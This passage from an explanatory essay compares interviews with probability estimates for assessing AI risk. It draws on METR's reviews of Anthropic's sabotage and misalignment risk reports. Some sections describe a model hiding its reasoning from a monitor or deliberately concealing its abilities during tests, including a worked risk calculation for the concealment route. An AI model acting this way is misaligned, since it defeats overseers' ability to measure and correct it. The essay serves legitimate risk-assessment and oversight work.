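In a reply published below the essay, a reader objects that uncertainty about extinction risk also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and think such restrictions would probably increase the risk. The reader asks how they can be so sure what would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why policies should not also have to help if it is high.

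This is a strong objection. The essay's partial answer is that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't make extinction less likely. A government without a trustworthy probability still has to choose what to do, and choosing to leave AI companies alone also has consequences.

### Does the argument also apply to accounts without numbers?

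Most of the argument against numerical estimates of AI risk applies equally to verbal ones. The claims "AI will probably escape our control" and "people will surely keep control" have no more support from past cases or theory than an estimate of 60% does. Narayanan and Kapoor praise the Center for AI Safety's short public statement on extinction risk for being blunt and leaving out numbers, but they strongly disagree with what it says.

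The objections to false precision and to scoring apply mainly to numbers. People can misuse a figure such as 3% by putting it straight into a cost-benefit calculation, which they can't quite do with a narrative account. But a narrative account can mislead because it is a good story, as the conjunction fallacy shows.

An account has one advantage in that other people can examine its claims. Even when they can't check the conclusion, they may be able to check whether a test measured what the expert says it did, or whether her reason supports her conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend that forecasters publish their evidence and explain how they reached their figures.

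### How METR checks a company's reasons

In October 2025 METR, a research organization that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotage, such as by secretly spoiling safety research. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) splits the case into its main claims, including one for each of nine ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. For each claim, the reviewers asked whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether they agreed with it. They graded each problem they found by whether it could change the overall conclusion.

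Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks. Part of its evidence was that people could easily trick the model into ignoring its instructions. METR replied that being easy to trick is almost no evidence of how well a model can carry out a complex plan. It graded this flaw in the evidence as minor because other evidence supported the claim.

METR found a more serious problem with the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the claim might be true, but that a model could still act on a bad goal without any long reasoning for a monitor to read. This slightly lowered METR's confidence, but it still agreed that the risk was low. The process also improved the case. An earlier version of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had responded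 to METR's criticism.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar case for the company's newer models in eight claims. The claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment (goals that people did not intend) affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Another is that safeguards would probably prevent more limited misalignment from causing catastrophic harm. The company concluded that the risk was low.

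In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

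Like the two experts who both said 10%, Anthropic and METR gave the same answer for different reasons, and those reasons have very different implications for the next model. If the risk is low because training has given the models good aims, it may stay low as they become more capable. But if the models just can't do much harm yet, every improvement in their abilities weakens the case that the risk is low. A company that accepts METR's reasons should look for signs of dangerous abilities and strengthen its monitoring before those abilities appear.

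Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Checking reasons can't show how often METR is right, and neither can the absence of a catastrophe so far, which we would expect whether the yearly risk was 1% or 0.01%.

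A bad argument can also have a true conclusion. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers an earlier report from February 2026, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. That finding alone did not mean that the risk was high.

Outsiders can check an expert's reasons only if they can see them. In November 2026 METR reviewed the August report's section on the same risk, this time with much more access to Anthropic's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),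 METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that was most informative for METR's conclusions, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence could be read in more than one way, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

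## How can interviews and probabilities be used together?

Interviews and probabilities work well together if the interview is used to define what the probability refers to. Most methods that combine them start with an account of how harm could happen, often drawn as a diagram, and collect probabilities later or not at all.

In *Analyzing Disaster Risks and Plans*, Fischhoff, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2006) point out that all risk analysts begin by looking for the factors that create or control a risk. Narrative analysts then fit these factors into a theme, such as organizational failure, while computational analysts give them probabilities. Disasters are so complex and new that they strain both approaches, so Fischhoff and colleagues propose combining the two, using plans for a bird flu pandemic as their example.

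People who hear experts' concern without a number may infer too high a probability. In October 2005, researchers asked public health experts how likely the bird flu virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most said about 10%. Technology experts who were due to attend the same meeting gave higher figures. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* suggests that they had seen how worried the health experts were and assumed that the probability must be high. But a 10% chance was worrying enough, because the virus was expected to kill 15% of those infected. This explanation is a guess, and the technology experts may instead have listened to the more worried minority of health experts.

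### The mental-models method

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the mental-models method about 30 years ago to help scientists tell people what they need to know to make a particular decision. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the method. Researchers ask the intended audience about their goals and options, and ask scientists what they know. They summarize the science in an influence diagram, where an arrow from one factor to another means that knowing about the first should change what you predict about the second. They then ask members of the audience to explain the risk in their own words, and compare these explanations with the diagram. Finally, they write material to fill the gaps in the audience's understanding and test it on readers.

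The diagram is called an expert model, but no single expert needs to have all of it in mind (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001, *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk*). Researchers can start from a template that runs from causes to effects, or list all the relevant factors and then work out how they connect. *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance* describes a study that did both.

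The interviews can also reveal gaps in the experts' knowledge. In Kenya, experts recommended dipping poultry carcasses in disinfectant to prevent food poisoning. They did not know that consumers avoided treated carcasses because they feared the chemicals.

In this method, researchers establish which decision the work is for, which factors matter and how those factors are connected before they ask for any numbers. They then use questionnaires to find out how common each belief is. Adding questionnaires would help with the small samples in critical-decision studies. For example, a company could interview five evaluators and then ask fifty others whether they also distrust a low hacking score when programming scores have risen.

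The method was designed to inform the public, so a company needs to make some changes before using it to question experts. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) say in *Mental Models Interviews* that researchers must largely finish the diagram before they plan the interviews, because it determines the topics. In a critical-decision interview, by contrast, the expert tells her story before anyone suggests topics. A company looking for dangers it has overlooked would probably do better to interview first and draw the diagram from the experts' answers.

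### From a diagram to probabilities

AI researchers have used several kinds of diagram. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses fault trees, which work backwards from a catastrophe to the combinations of events that could cause it. A Bayesian network also includes each factor's probability for every combination of values of the factors that point to it. A yes-or-no factor with three yes-or-no causes needs 2³ = 8 probabilities, and one with five needs 32. The diagram therefore determines which questions the experts must answer, and how many.

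An analyst can lose information when turning a causal diagram into a Bayesian network. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) includes a causal map with feedback loops, in which ineffective regulation of AI reduces support for new regulation. Standard Bayesian networks can't directly represent loops, as Jackson and colleagues point out, so the analyst has to leave out part of the map.

Large networks also need many probabilities. *Evaluation of a verbal-numerical probability scale* (Witteman and Renooij, 2002) describes a network for choosing treatments for oesophageal cancer. The network needed 4,000 probabilities from two experts. The usual method of asking people to choose between lotteries was too slow, and the experts disliked gambling with patients' health, even hypothetically. The researchers instead described each situation in a short text beside a scale marked with both words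 and percentages. The experts could then give 150 to 175 probabilities an hour, so all 4,000 would take about 23 to 27 hours.

The researchers asked for rough answers at first, because they could later calculate which ones affected the results most and refine only those. Even with the rough answers, the network correctly diagnosed 85% of patients. The experts said they thought more in words when they felt less certain. The study is an encouraging example of combining words and numbers, but the researchers could check their network against real patients, and nobody has comparable records for most serious AI risks.

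*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map the main disagreements about catastrophic AI risk, using published work and discussions with experts. The team's software can include probabilities, but the team wanted to understand the disagreements before asking experts for numbers. People who give different dates for human-level AI may disagree about how fast the technology is improving, or may just mean different things by "human-level".

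The team tried a card-sorting exercise meant to show which AI safety terms people understood differently, so that a later question about probability would mean the same thing to everyone. Participants grouped cards with these terms, explained their choices and added cards for anything missing. When the team described the exercise, only its own members had tried it, and they had found no good way to summarize the results except through long discussion.

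### Climate storylines

Climate scientists sometimes use storylines, which trace one plausible course of events, such as a particular storm crossing a warmer sea, and deliberately leave out how likely it is. They specify the storm's path and how much the climate has warmed, then work out the consequences. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, so the same storm could bring roughly 14% more rain in a climate that is two degrees warmer. A city can use this figure to check whether its drains would cope, even if nobody knows how likely the storm is.

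An AI company could use a storyline in the same way, by supposing that criminals have stolen its model and working out what they would do and which safeguards would still work. It could do the same for a permanent loss of human control, for which experts have no past cases to base a probability on. But a storyline doesn't show how much a company should spend on preventing one danger rather than another, and a vivid one may make the event seem likely.

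### Combining the methods in the delayed release

Suppose the company had questioned the evaluator on the Monday evening, when she knew only that the model had solved 9 of 40 break-in exercises and that the score looked wrong. The critical decision method is meant for past incidents, but an interviewer can adapt many of its probes to an unfinished case. Hindsight couldn't have influenced the evaluator's answers, because she didn't yet know what had caused the low score.

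In the interview, she describes the cue she noticed (the rising programming scores), a similar case (the full disk) and the ten-minute retest she wants, which would use an exercise with a known solution. She and the interviewer then write down how the odd score could lead to serious harm, which they define as a hospital shutdown costing €500 million within a year. The interviewer asks for probabilities only after they have done this.

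| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| The low score comes from a real fault in the test, which hides what the model can do | 30% |
| Nobody notices the fault, and the model reaches users without extra safeguards | 40% |
| Criminals use the model to cause a hospital shutdown | 10% |

0.30 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.012, or 1.2%

The company can now compare the risk with the cost of avoiding it. A 1.2% chance of losing €500 million is an expected loss of €6 million. A two-week delay that costs €2 million is worthwhile if it removes more than a third of the risk.

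The ten-minute retest looks even better. If it would catch nine out of ten faults that would otherwise go unnoticed, the second probability falls from 40% to 4% and the total to 0.12%, which is worth €5.4 million. But someone who had received only the 1.2%, or even all three probabilities, would not know that such a retest was possible. That information is only in the interview record, along with the cue that made her suspicious and the earlier case it reminded her of. A colleague who reads the record can look for the same pattern in the next model.

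The company can also check part of the estimate by Wednesday, when it should know whether the test was faulty. If it collects such estimates for many odd results, it can measure the evaluator's calibration. Her 10% estimate for a shutdown is much harder to check.

### Reading the result back

The interviewer then reads the steps and probabilities back to the evaluator and asks whether they match what she thinks. When she hears the last step, she realizes that her 10% is too low because she had been imagining a model with the company's extra safeguards. Under the company's rules, a model that scores below 20 doesn't get any. She raises the 10% to 25%, which increases the total to 3% and the expected loss to €15 million.

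A number can also reveal a gap in the account. The evaluator's 30% chance that the test is faulty leaves a 70% chance that it is not, which surprises the interviewer, whose notes contain only reasons to distrust the score. The evaluator explains that the developers had removed a lot of material about hacking from the training data, so the model may really be worse at hacking. She hadn't mentioned this because the interviewer had asked only about what worried her. She keeps her estimate at 30%, and the interviewer adds her explanation to the record.

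When the interviewer reads the result back, the evaluator might change a number or her story just to make the two match, because people like to appear consistent. The interviewer should therefore keep the original answers and write down the reason for each change.

### Order and cost

Explaining how a disaster could happen tends to make it seem more likely, so the interview may have raised all three probabilities. Asking for the numbers first could instead lead the evaluator to choose reasons that support them. Witteman and Renooij found that reversing the order of their questions made no difference to 107 students' answers. But the questions were eight short puzzles, such as the chance that two people in a group of 20 share a birthday, and none required telling a story, so the result is weak evidence about interviews.

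A company could ask an evaluator for a quick private estimate before the interview and another afterwards, much as the IDEA protocol does before and after a discussion. If her estimate rises although she has not mentioned any new evidence, the storytelling may be responsible. However, she may keep her second estimate too close to her first. Asking half the evaluators for an estimate only after the interview would help the company measure this effect.

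If each interview takes as long to conduct and code as the fire officers' interviews did, interviews with ten experts would take 50 to 90 hours before anyone gave a probability. It would be quicker to interview two or three people, draw a diagram from their accounts and ask the others to correct it. The company could then collect rough probabilities and spend more time only on those that affect the decision.

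### When experts draw different diagrams

Experts may disagree about what belongs in the diagram as well as about the probabilities. Suppose a colleague adds a route that the evaluator left out, in which the model deliberately hides its ability. He thinks this is 5% likely, with an 80% chance that nobody notices and, if nobody does, a 25% chance of a shutdown. This adds 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 1%, so his total is 4%, compared with her 3%. The retest would not help with this route, because working equipment can't show whether a model is holding back.

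The company can check whether the disagreement affects its choice. The table compares the retest with a set of safeguards that would halve the chance of a shutdown on every route.

| Diagram | No action | Retest | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's | 3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Colleague's, with hiding 5% likely | 4% | 1.3% | 2% |
| Colleague's, with hiding 20% likely | 7% | 4.3% | 3.5% |

If the colleague thinks hiding is 5% likely, both experts prefer the retest. If he thinks it is 20% likely, he would prefer the safeguards, and the company should find out more about hiding before it decides.

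Jackson and colleagues report that there is no agreement on which type of diagram suits which AI risk, and that results from different types are hard to compare. Participants in the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling increasingly agreed that the field should use several models of a risk instead of looking for the best one. If the models give similar results, people can have more confidence in them, and if the results differ, people can see which assumptions matter most. Even when the models give different estimates of the size of the risk, the same safeguard may come out best in all of them.

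The workshop paper also suggests averaging the results, as weather forecasters do when they give more weight to models that have predicted well. That is harder to justify for catastrophic AI risks, because there are no past catastrophes to test the models against.

Adding detail to a diagram may not help. Going from five quantities to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from ten to 45. Most current models treat the quantities as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. Workshop participants doubted that the available evidence justifies very detailed models, which can make results look more accurate than they are.

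### The case against combining them

One objection is that people will remember the number and forget the account. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which covers the European Food Safety Authority's approach, favours quantitative analysis but warns that it can give "an exaggerated impression of accuracy". A manager who sees "3%" at the top of a report may never read that it covers only one route to harm. The company could require every summary to name that route next to the figure, but it can't make people read further.

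Combining words and numbers can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Witteman and Renooij gave some students a scale with both words and percentages and others a scale with percentages only. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but students who used the combined scale were more certain. Among arts students, average certainty was 3.45 out of 5 with the combined scale and 2.92 with percentages alone. An evaluator who tells a coherent story and then gives a number for each step might similarly feel more certain.

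Interviews and probabilities can also partly check each other if one team interviews some evaluators and another team asks different evaluators for probabilities. When both come from the same conversation, their agreement is much weaker evidence, because the same mistake may have affected the story and the numbers. A company with twenty evaluators could separate the methods this way, but the company in the example can't, because only one of its evaluators noticed the problem.

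Kutej and Rass conclude that hybrid methods for representing uncertainty in risk management need more work. For now, a company should combine interviews and probabilities only when a decision needs both.

### Which decisions need which?

| Decision | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a risk is above a legal limit of 1 in 1,000 | A number | "Unlikely" could mean above or below the limit |
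| How much to charge for insurance | A number | The price depends on the expected loss |
| What the next test should check | An account | The cues and earlier cases show where tests go wrong |
| How to train new evaluators | An account | They need to learn what to notice |
| Whether to release, delay or restrict a model | Both | The account supplies the options, and numbers help compare their costs |
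| When to repeat a risk assessment | Both | The account lists the assumptions, and numbers show which matter most |

The division is less strict in practice. A regulator will want to know how a company arrived at the number it gave her, though she doesn't need a two-hour interview about every figure. A company training evaluators also doesn't need to assign a probability to each lesson.

The last row matters because AI systems change quickly. Workshop participants recommended recording the assumptions behind each number and updating a risk model when important evidence changes, not just on fixed dates. For example, the evaluator gave 40% on the assumption that nobody checks the equipment before a test. Once the company makes such checks routine, the 40% and the total are both out of date.

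The purpose also affects how complete a number has to be. Jackson and colleagues write that rough estimates, or ones that are probably too low, may be enough for choosing between safeguards, but that enforcing a limit may require a cautious upper estimate. The evaluator's 3% is enough to justify spending ten minutes on the retest, but not to conclude that the model's total risk is below a 5% limit, because it leaves out every other way the model could cause harm.
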